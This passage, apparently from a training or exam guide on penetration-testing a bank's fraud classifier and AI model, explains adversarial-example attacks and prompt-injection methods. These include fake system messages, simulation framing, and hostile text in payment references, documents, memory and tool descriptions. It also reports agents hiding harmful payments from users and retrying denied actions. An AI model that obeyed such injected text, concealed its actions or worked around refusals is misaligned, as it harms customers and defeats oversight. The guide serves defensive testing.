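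The bank trained its own classifier, so the tester can examine the training data. They can check who had permission to change the labels, compare a sample with the fraud team's case files, and retrain the classifier on records from a trusted period to see which decisions change. These checks could reveal crude poisoning, such as hundreds of thefts relabelled as genuine transactions, but they might miss a few dozen well-chosen records.

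For the assistant, the practical defence is to limit what a backdoor could do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because the attack has to end in an action whatever triggered it. If customers must confirm every new payee in the bank's app, a backdoored model can't pay a new one by itself. The tester can test that control without first finding a backdoor.

### What a candidate should produce

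By the end of this stage, a candidate should have produced a scope document, a component map and a provenance record, all of which an examiner can mark without running any attacks.

The scope document needs enough detail that another tester could follow it without calling the bank. It should list the test accounts and permitted addresses, include the supplier's written permission, set the query budget, define what counts as a finding, and give the phone number of someone who can stop the test. If the tester will use an agent, the document should also include the agent's exact instructions.

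To test how well a candidate maps the system's components, an examiner could leave one out of the system description, such as a second model that filters customers' messages, and see whether the candidate finds it.

The provenance record lists where each part came from, what evidence supports that, and what remains unknown. For the bank, part of it might read:

| Part | Origin | Evidence | Still unknown |
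|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Supplier, version named in the contract | Supplier's written statement | Training data; any backdoor |
| Embedding model | Public repository | Hash matches the publisher's; safetensors format | Training data; any backdoor |
| Fraud classifier | Trained by the bank | Training log; hash of the file in use | Effect of any altered labels |
| Training labels | Fraud team's case files | Tester compared 500 labels with the cases | Accuracy of the other labels |
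| Python packages | Public registry | Fixed versions and hashes | Flaws nobody has found yet |

The last column is probably the best test of a candidate's judgement. A candidate who writes "no backdoor" beside a rented language model, for example, has claimed something no tester could have checked.

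## Crafting adversarial inputs for classifiers

Suppose the tester has a copy of the bank's fraud classifier and a fraudulent transaction that it flags. In an evasion attack, the tester uses some calculus to alter the transaction slightly so that the classifier no longer flags it.

### The problem and a one-step attack

A classifier receives the details of a payment as a list of numbers called *features*. Call this list x, the correct answer ("fraud") y, and the tester's change δ. The *loss*, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training lowers the loss, and an attacker tries to raise it:

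find the δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, with no feature changing by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the problem honest. Without it, the tester could replace the theft with somebody's electricity bill.

Trying every combination of changes is hopeless when there are 1,000 features. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient instead. The gradient g has one number per feature, which gives how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. For small changes,

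L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The tester can maximise each term separately. A term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows, so the best change is

δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM. It needs only one gradient, which standard machine-learning libraries compute automatically.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a bank's fraud classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01. It multiplies each feature by its weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score s. It calculates the probability of fraud as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the bank holds any payment with a probability above 0.5, which corresponds to a score above zero.

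The theft scores +0.6, a fraud probability of 0.65, so the bank holds the payment. The correct answer is "fraud", so the loss rises as the score falls. Because all the weights are positive, FGSM with ε = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from every feature. Each subtraction lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but the 1,000 subtractions lower it by 1.0, to −0.4. The probability is now 0.40, and the bank lets the payment go.

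If the tester instead added or subtracted the same 0.1 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03.

The number of features also matters. If each feature varies independently between ordinary payments with a standard deviation of 1, the scores of those payments have a standard deviation of about 0.32, and FGSM moves the theft's score by three times that. A classifier with 10 features of weight 0.1 would have the same standard deviation in its scores, but FGSM would move the theft's score by only 0.1. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of features, while the shift FGSM causes grows in proportion to the number of features.

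For this kind of model, FGSM finds the worst possible change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a similar model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. It also worked on neural networks, which they attributed to the networks behaving almost linearly. That explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This matters to testers because a gradient computed at the starting input may point the wrong way further along.

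### Taking several smaller steps

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) deals with this by recomputing the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move each feature by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
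3. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, perhaps 50 times. Then start again from another random point, and keep the best result.

For example, a feature that starts at 0.50 may move between 0.40 and 0.60 if ε is 0.1. Suppose the random start puts it at 0.53 and α is 0.04. It moves to 0.57 and then to 0.61, which the projection cuts to 0.60. If the gradient then changes sign, the feature goes back to 0.56. FGSM can't reverse like this because it takes a single step to the limit.

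Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better.

The paper also used PGD as a defence. In *adversarial training*, the developer attacks each training example and trains the model on the altered version. The paper's best model still correctly classified 46% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, now lists the defence at 44.04% under a stronger attack, a smaller drop than most defences have shown.

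A tester may also want the smallest change that fools the classifier, rather than the most damaging one within a limit. The Carlini–Wagner attacks search for it by penalising larger changes while rewarding a higher loss. For the bank, the result shows how little each theft would have to change to go undetected.

### Changing a few features, or attacking from outside

FGSM and PGD change nearly every feature a little. A thief is more likely to be able to change a few features a lot, which calls for a *sparse* attack. The tester uses the gradient to pick the most influential features and changes only those.

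In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) crafted adversarial inputs for Magika, a Google model that identifies file types. Gmail uses Magika to help send each attachment to the right malware scanner, so an attacker who fools it can keep a malicious file away from the scanner most likely to catch it. The version they attacked reads up to 1,536 bytes of a file. They fooled it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes.

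A byte has to be a whole number, so the attack can't change it by 0.1. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each byte, tries a random batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Nasr and colleagues adapted this method from an attack on language models.

All of these attacks need the model's weights, but a tester without them can query the classifier instead. If the classifier's API returns a score, the tester can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one feature at a time, which takes 2,000 queries for 1,000 features. Random search, which alters a few features and keeps the change if the score improves, often takes fewer queries. If the API returns only "held" or "passed", the tester can start from a payment that passes and gradually make it more like the theft, undoing the last change whenever the bank holds it. The number of queries matters because each could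 be a real payment for a thief, and a bank may well notice somebody who makes 2,000 odd payments.

In a *transfer attack*, the tester crafts inputs using the gradients of another model trained for the same job, then tries them on the target. This can work because different models often make the same mistakes, but it is usually less effective than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 model that scored 46% under direct attack scored more than 64% under transfer. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe.

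### Showing that the altered input still works

In the worked example, the tester changed 1,000 features. A thief could not do that, because many of them describe the victim's past payments. If the thief controls only 20 features and changes each by 0.1, the score falls by 0.02 and the bank still holds the payment. To bring the score below zero, the thief would have to change all 20 by more than 3. The tester has to find out whether a thief could do this. It may be impossible, or it may be easy if the features include the payment amount and the classifier gives it a large weight.

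Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the *feature space*, the numbers a model receives, from the *problem space*, the real objects behind them. An attacker often can't turn an altered list of numbers back into a working object. They list four constraints that a real attack has to satisfy, which apply to three common targets roughly as follows:

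| Constraint | Stolen payment | Malware file | Road sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the attacker can make | Amount, hour and payee, but not the account's history | Bytes that the program doesn't depend on | Stickers or paint on the sign |
| What must stay the same | The thief receives the money | The program runs and does its damage | Drivers read the sign as before |
| Plausibility | A fraud analyst sees an ordinary payment | A malware analyst sees an ordinary file | Passers-by see dirt or graffiti |
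| Processing it must survive | Rounding and payment limits | Removal of unused code | Distance, angle, light and the camera |

Changing one feature can also alter others. If a thief splits £900 into five payments of £180, each payment is smaller but the number of payments that day rises. The tester should therefore make the altered payments in the test copy of the bank's system, let the bank's own code compute the features, and check that the money arrives. To test an altered road sign, the tester would print it and photograph it from several distances.

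Nobody can write a program that decides in every case whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues use automated tests to check that altered malware still works. They built Android apps that got past a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it. In experiments on a set of 170,000 apps, creating each evasive app took a few minutes on average. Having to keep the malware working makes an attack harder, but an attacker can still automate it.

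### How a test can make a weak model look strong

If the tester's attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may be poor. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that one defended image model classified 62.29% of images correctly under FGSM but only 49.10% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, which uses random search, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

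Even testing with 50-step PGD can overstate a model's robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a model that scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Another model in the paper, trained only against FGSM with a fairly large ε, classified 80.23% of unaltered images correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack. A tester who used only FGSM could easily have approved it.

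Some defences hide the gradient without making the model any safer. In k-Winners-Take-All, for example, each layer of the network keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless for guiding an attack. RobustBench lists a model with this defence at 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but at 7.40% after an evaluation that restarted Square Attack 30 times.

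If an attack that ignores gradients beats one that uses them, the model's gradients may be misleading. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) applies this test and reports that the other attacks in AutoAttack found nothing its main gradient attacks had missed, which is consistent with reliable gradients.

Gradients can also disappear by accident. Suppose the bank rounds every amount to the nearest £10 before classifying it. A change of a penny then almost never affects the score, so the gradient for the amount is zero nearly everywhere. The tester can get around this with a technique called *backward pass differentiable approximation*, which keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient. If the classifier consists of decision trees, as many fraud models do, it has no useful gradient, and the tester has to use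 queries or transfer instead.

Attacks also fail when the tester hasn't adapted them to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence were trying such attacks on it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences and broke them all. Most of the defences added no robustness, although the attacks didn't reduce every model's accuracy to zero.

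"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) describes attacks that broke thirteen published defences. These attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximise a loss that didn't really measure success, so even a perfect search would have failed.

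For example, the bank may add a detector that flags unusual payments. If the tester attacks only the classifier, the detector may catch every altered theft, and the system will look safe. Tramèr and colleagues found a method that works well against many detectors. At the bank, the tester would choose an honest payment and alter the theft until the network's internal values for the two nearly match, leaving little difference for the detector to flag.

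Language models can now automate some adaptive attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that such attacks can't be automated seems too strong. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language models could break published defences by themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, reduced the accuracy of one defended model from 93% to zero. Other defences withstood the attacks, including one that kept its model at 80% accuracy against every language model that produced a result. The language models tested are well over a year old, and newer ones would presumably break more defences.

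### What the best defences achieve

On RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the attacker may change each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In April 2026, the top model classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked images correctly. A model with no defence scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% on attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best score under attack was 42.66%.

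MeanSparse, the second-placed model on CIFAR-10, shows why it matters to adapt attacks to the model being tested. It scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its extra component lowered its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls it the most robust model, using the higher figure.

RobustBench's operators say adaptive tests take too much time and can't be standardised, so they restrict the kinds of defence they accept and test them all with AutoAttack. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it would be a poor reason to skip adaptive tests in a penetration test, where the client is paying for an attack on one particular system.

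Defended models also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 41 defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones of the same architecture, and the defended ones were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average. Image results may not carry over to payments, but a similar loss there would block many honest customers. A tester who recommends adversarial training should warn the bank of this risk. The training also may not protect against kinds of changes it didn't include, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). A classifier hardened against tiny changes to every feature could still miss a theft with large changes to three of them.

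### Do attackers bother with gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues state the main objection to these techniques in the title of their 2022 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they couldn't identify a single attacker who had computed gradients. Criminals have easier options, such as cropping a logo or trying at a different hour.

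*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are the practical threat to machine-learning systems that detect network intrusions. Outside attackers don't have the model's weights and can't query it freely. Its input features also depend on one another, so many of the changes a gradient suggests are impossible. The paper also argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks add a lot of overhead and achieve little for these systems.

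Nasr and colleagues accept that real criminals very rarely use gradient attacks, but they found a case where gradients were the easier route. Hiding malware by hand is laborious, whereas anyone could have computed Magika's gradients because Google had published the model with the same weights that Gmail used. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also got malware past the whole detection system as a proof of concept. Google has since deployed a defended model, and a well-resourced attacker now needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

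That is good evidence that attackers could profit from using gradients against a malware detector, but not that any have. Whether they could do so against other targets probably depends on their access to the classifier. A thief has no copy of a bank's fraud classifier and must attempt a payment for each query, so the objection is fairly strong for fraud. It is weaker if the bank bought a classifier that many other banks use, or if an employee leaks the weights. Content filters look more exposed. Someone who uploads a banned image can often see within minutes whether it stayed up and then easily try again, and a filter built on a public model is open to transfer attacks. Both judgements are inferences from the malware case, not findings about fraud classifiers or content filters.

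The bank still has a reason to pay for a test that uses gradients. Thousands of thieves trying random attacks may eventually find a weakness that one tester would miss in a week without gradients. A sensible tester tries simple attacks first, then uses gradients, restricted to the features a thief controls, to look for weaknesses those attacks missed. If splitting payments already gets most thefts past the classifier, the report should begin with that finding.

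### What a candidate needs, and a fair exam task

The mathematics is roughly first-year university level:

- vectors, weighted sums and ways to measure the size of a change
- derivatives and the chain rule, which libraries use to compute gradients
- the logistic function, and the usual loss for classifiers (cross-entropy)
- enough probability to compare an attack with random changes

Candidates also need to write Python, load a model in a library such as PyTorch, and compute a gradient with respect to the input, whereas most tutorials only cover gradients with respect to the weights. Attack libraries such as Foolbox and CleverHans include ready-made versions of FGSM and PGD, but candidates should be able to write PGD themselves, because they'll have to replace the projection step with the client's real constraints. Hack The Box sensibly teaches gradient attacks before sparse changes.

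Anyone can download RobustBench's models, which makes them useful for practice. If a student's attack leaves a model at 60% accuracy and RobustBench lists that model at 44%, the attack needs more work.

For the exam, the examiner could give the candidate a fraud classifier with its weights, the code that computes its features, and a test payment system. The candidate would also get 50 fraudulent payments that the classifier catches and a list of the fields a thief controls, and would have four hours to get as many of the payments through as possible. An altered payment would count only if the payment system accepts it, the classifier passes it, and at least 90% of the original sum reaches the thief's account.

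A shorter second part would use a classifier with a rounding step that hides the gradient. The candidate would have to explain why a standard attack fails and then adapt it. For both parts, the candidate would report the attack's success rate alongside the success rate of random changes within the same limits.

The examiner should attack both classifiers before setting the pass mark, since some thefts may have no workable alteration. If the examiner's best attack gets 30 of the 50 through, 20 might be a fair requirement. Retraining the classifiers for each sitting would stop candidates from passing with leaked answers.

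## Testing language models and agents with hostile text

Unlike the bank's fraud classifier, which takes numbers as input and can be attacked using calculus, the bank's assistant takes text, so most attacks on it are written. The tester tries to word a message or document so that the assistant pays someone the customer didn't intend to pay, or shows one customer another's records.

### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

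A language model reads the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens and computes each new word from all of it. Special tokens mark where the system prompt ends and a customer's message or a fetched document begins, but they only label the text. Nothing in the computation stops a sentence in an invoice from having as much influence as one in the system prompt. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, which usually works, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

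The bank also can't have the model ignore all instructions in documents. An invoice legitimately tells the reader whom to pay, how much and by when, and a customer who uploads one may want the assistant to act on it. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores them all does badly. Whether an instruction is hostile depends on who wrote it and what the customer wanted, and both are hard to tell from the text alone.

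Attackers exploit this by imitating a more trusted source. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition held that year in which variants of a fake system message worked against every model in every scenario. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

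### Jailbreaks and two kinds of injection

The three main attacks differ in who writes the hostile text and whose wishes it overrides.

| Attack | Writer | Overrides | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The model developer's restrictions | A customer gets advice on laundering money |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The bank's instructions | A customer gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt |
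| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user's request | A supplier's invoice makes the assistant pay a thief |

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap. NIST counts a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompt injection, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reserves "prompt injection" for attacks that go against the user's intent. Whichever term a test report uses, it should therefore state who wrote the hostile text and who was harmed.

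Indirect injection is usually the bigger worry for the bank. A customer who tricks the assistant into sending her own £40 to a friend has only done what she could have done in the app. A direct attack becomes serious when it lets her do something she isn't allowed to do, such as see another customer's balance or make a payment above her limit.

### Choosing a forbidden outcome

The test begins with an outcome that the bank forbids and software can check, such as money leaving a test account for a payee the customer didn't name. To detect leaks, the bank can put a unique invented reference number in each test customer's record. The tester can then search every reply and outgoing request for another customer's number.

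This approach comes from research benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases for agents with tools. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo places hostile text where untrusted data would naturally appear, then checks the final state of the simulated environment, such as whether funds moved in a simulated bank.

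AgentDojo also gives the agent the hostile task as an ordinary user request, a control that testers should copy. If the assistant can't make a certain payment even when the customer asks for it, perhaps because the payment tool is broken, then a failed injection is no evidence that the model resists hostile text.

Checking the bank's ledger is better than asking another model to judge the conversation, because the ledger shows whether a payment left the account. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of 40 long tasks for agents with command-line access, a language model judged that 19.6% of attacks had succeeded, while programmed checks found 15.4%. The judge counted any influence on the agent's actions or decisions, which may explain part of the gap.

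### What to write

Public competitions have made the main classes of attack fairly familiar:

- False authority: text that looks like a system message, a company policy or a new set of rules.
- False reasoning: text that imitates the model's own private reasoning and concludes that the action is fine.
- False prerequisite: a claim that the customer's task can't go ahead until the assistant has done something else first.
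- False setting: a claim that the session has restarted, or that everything is a simulation.
- Disguise: an instruction in an encoding, an image or a less common language.

A tester should try several attack strategies. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in their competition, discussed below, into 27 strategies, and the three most successful had nearly equal success rates of 4.3%, 4.1% and 4.0%. An attack's wording, and how well that wording fits the task, probably matter more than the strategy.

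### Placing it in every channel

The tester next lists every channel through which text reaches the model and tests each one separately, because results from one channel are weak evidence about another. In *LivePI* (2026), hostile text in a group chat worked against every model tested, while hostile emails succeeded only 2% to 20% of the time.

At the bank, customers' messages and uploaded files are the obvious channels, but payment references are easier to miss. A thief can put hostile text in the reference of a one-penny payment to a customer, and the assistant will read it when the customer asks about recent payments. Four other channels take more work to test.

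A planted document does nothing until the software fetches it, so the tester needs to measure how often the software fetches it and how often the model then follows its hidden instruction. Suppose the tester adds a page to the test copy's document store and asks 100 typical questions. The software fetches the page for 30 of them, and the model follows the instruction in 6 of those 30. An attacker can get the page fetched more often by using the words customers use, which moves the page's embedding closer to those of their questions. The bank can get it fetched less often by restricting who may add pages, but to make the model follow the instruction less often, it has to change the model or what the model may do. The tester must also find out how a stranger could add a page. The finding is less urgent if only three employees can add pages than if the store automatically takes in customers'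 letters.

**Stored memory.** Some assistants save notes for later conversations. The tester plants text in one session, then makes an ordinary request in a new session to see whether the text affects the response. In a real attack, the text may not take effect for weeks, and by then someone investigating a payment, for example, is unlikely to connect it with the invoice that contained the text. The tester should also check whether customers can see and delete the notes, and whether notes from one customer's session appear in another's.

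**Tool descriptions.** A model chooses tools by reading a description of each. With MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, an outside company may supply that description and change it after the bank has approved the tool. In the test copy, the tester can add instructions about payments to the description of a harmless tool, such as a currency converter, and check whether the assistant then uses the payment tool differently. If the bank records a hash of each approved description, it can block later changes.

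**Messages between agents.** Suppose the bank has one agent read invoices and another make payments. The payment agent receives only the first agent's summary, which looks trustworthy because it comes from inside the bank. The tester checks whether a hostile instruction in the invoice ends up in the summary. Separately, the tester sends the payment agent a forged message to see whether the software verifies the sender. OffSec's *Advanced AI Red Teaming (AI-300)*, the syllabus for OSAI, includes manipulating messages and impersonating agents.

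OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke agents into following them, so 52% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

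### Tracing what follows

When an attack seems to work, the tester reads the log of tool calls. A successful attack on the bank might look like this:

1. The document tool returns the text of an invoice, including a hidden instruction.
2. The model asks the payee tool to add an account number that appears only in the invoice.
3. The payee tool adds it without consulting the customer.
4. The model asks the payment tool to send £180, and the tool sends it.
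5. The assistant gives the customer a correct summary of the invoice and doesn't mention the payment.

The model went wrong at step 2, but ordinary software could have stopped the theft at step 3 or step 4. The tester should send the same requests directly to both tools to check whether they also have an access-control flaw.

If the bank has a confirmation screen, the tester checks where its contents come from. A screen that displays the model's description of a payment might read "Pay electricity bill" while the money goes elsewhere. The screen should show the payee's name and account number from the actual request, and the approval should cover only that request. The tester should also check what the agent does after a refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denied action in 5% of test runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did.

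Step 5 matters because customers tend to see only the final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generally counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action about 16% of the time and hid it in about 53% of those cases, for a published success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a published rate of 0.5% and hid the action in 23.7% of cases where it took it, so it must have taken the action about 2% of the time. The bank loses the money whether or not the customer finds out, so how often the agent takes the harmful action is closer to what the bank needs to know.

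### What two competitions found

The largest body of public evidence comes from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. In one, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, competing for a share of $171,800. The UK and US government AI safety institutes coordinated the judging. Automated judges ruled first, and human experts handled appeals.

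Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every forbidden behaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports these success rates, which are per user session (per attempt, the overall rate works out at only about 3.4%):

| Forbidden behaviour | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
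| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks were far more successful, especially at causing actions, which is a concern for an assistant that can make payments. The comparison wasn't controlled, though, because participants chose which scenarios to attack and how. Some scenarios may have been both easier and better suited to indirect attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a second competition, on indirect injection. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, with at least one success against each model. Agents using business tools, the closest match to the bank's assistant, were the most vulnerable. Attacks on them succeeded in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents.

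Those participants had unusual advantages, because they could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A thief would have to discover the bank's tools first, but could also try over several turns, which the competition didn't allow.

The results also suggest that a tester with little access to the bank's assistant might save time by practising on a strong model first. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with only small changes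 in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Defences under attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested how 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection would perform if the attacker adapted to them, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for the image defences they broke. The published attack success rates for most of the 12 were near zero, but they usually came from tests using a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack designed for something else.

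In each round of the researchers' automated attacks, a program proposes hostile texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and keeps and revises the best texts. In one version, a language model rewrites the promising texts. In another, reinforcement learning also updates the weights of the model that writes them. Gradient attacks worked on one defence but were generally unreliable, because text can't change by a tiny amount. One well-known gradient method needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to tune a string of 20 tokens. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

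| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks some text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | – | 71% |
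| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | – | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. These figures assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. Somebody emailing invoices to the bank's customers has neither, but the bank can give its tester both, so that the test can find defences that survive only because thieves give up too soon.

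All 12 defences try either to detect hostile text or to make the model resist it. None limits what an agent can do after an attack succeeds, so the study is not evidence against defences that do.

Nguyen and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion about defensive prompts. On a set of cases where attacks often worked, adding defensive instructions reduced success from 58.2% to 14.3%, though it also made some models worse at their ordinary tasks. The results probably differ because their attackers used prepared scenarios and didn't revise them against the new instructions. A defensive prompt is therefore worth having, since it is easy to add and stops many attacks that haven't been adapted to it, but the bank shouldn't rely on it to protect money.

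### How current models do

Models have improved a lot since those competitions. The attacks collected in 2025 made nearly every agent of the time fail on most behaviours within 10 to 100 tries. According to TechFeed, Claude models resisted almost all of them by summer 2026, and Anthropic had switched to a newer set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic estimates that an attacker using the newer set of attacks has a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Sol's rate on that set was 27.0%, so the set seems to be harder, and Astra's result can't be compared directly with Opus 5's.

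Averages can also hide a weak spot. When Opus 5 operated a computer screen, attackers succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%). All of those successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where attackers succeeded in about 7.5% of 200 attempts. If the bank's assistant resembled that scenario, the average would greatly understate its risk.

In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 in browsers, no injection attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when the company used its strongest safeguards, which check both what tools return and what the model does next. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. For Claude Mythos 5, adding them reduced the number from 71 to none. The Decoder's headline suggests that Opus 5 may have solved injection in browsers. The results are good evidence that a product can be much safer than its model, though Anthropic was testing its own product, with only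 ten attempts per scenario. A bank that uses the model through an API and builds its own assistant doesn't necessarily get those safeguards.

### Scanners and people

Automated tools can do part of this work. Garak, an open-source scanner maintained by Nvidia, sends a model a large library of known attacks and uses detectors to flag bad replies. With PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for building such tests, one model can write and revise attacks over several turns while another scores the results. Antisyphon Training's 16-hour course, *Attacking, Defending, and Leveraging AI-LLM Systems*, teaches a third tool, Deepteam, alongside custom tooling.

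Scanners can try hundreds of known jailbreaks and encodings overnight and repeat them whenever the supplier updates the model. They are weaker on anything particular to the bank. A scanner run only against the chat window never puts text in a payment reference or checks the ledger, so it could miss the £180 theft. A tester can connect PyRIT to both, but much of the skill then lies in making those connections. Scanners can also raise false alarms by flagging rude but harmless replies.

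A clean scan mostly shows that the known attacks failed. Spotlighting looked excellent by that standard. Adaptive tools do better, but on a selected set of defences and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people succeeded every time. The human result counts a success by any one of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a single hired tester would beat the program. Automated attackers have also probably improved since 2025. OpenAI now trains its models against one called GPT-Red, so Astra's near-perfect resistance to GPT-Red is less impressive than its result on Gray Swan's attacks.

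A sensible plan for a one-week test would be to run a scanner on the first night, have the tester spend most of the week on the channels that lead to payments and records, and automate variations of any attacks that nearly work.

### Defences a tester must be able to judge

Since hostile text will sometimes get through, the bank needs to limit the damage. A tester should know how each of these defences fails and what drawbacks it has.

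**Limited privileges.** The assistant's tools should reach only the logged-in customer's accounts, and perhaps pay only people she has paid before. The payment system enforces these limits, so hostile text can't change them. The drawback is that she has to add new payees herself. The tester should look for old tools with wider access, and for harm that is still possible within the limits, such as a payment to a thief she has paid before.

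The software can **separate the plan from untrusted data** by fixing the steps before anything reads the invoice, for example "read the amount, then draft a payment to the payee the customer named". Text in the invoice then can't add a step. A second model with no tools extracts the amount, and the software accepts only a number. Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach, tracking where information came from and restricting where it may go, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such designs take more engineering, often need extra model calls, and handle open-ended requests poorly. An assistant asked to "deal with this letter", for example, can't plan without reading the letter. The invoice can still contain a false amount, so the tester should attack the values as well as the steps.

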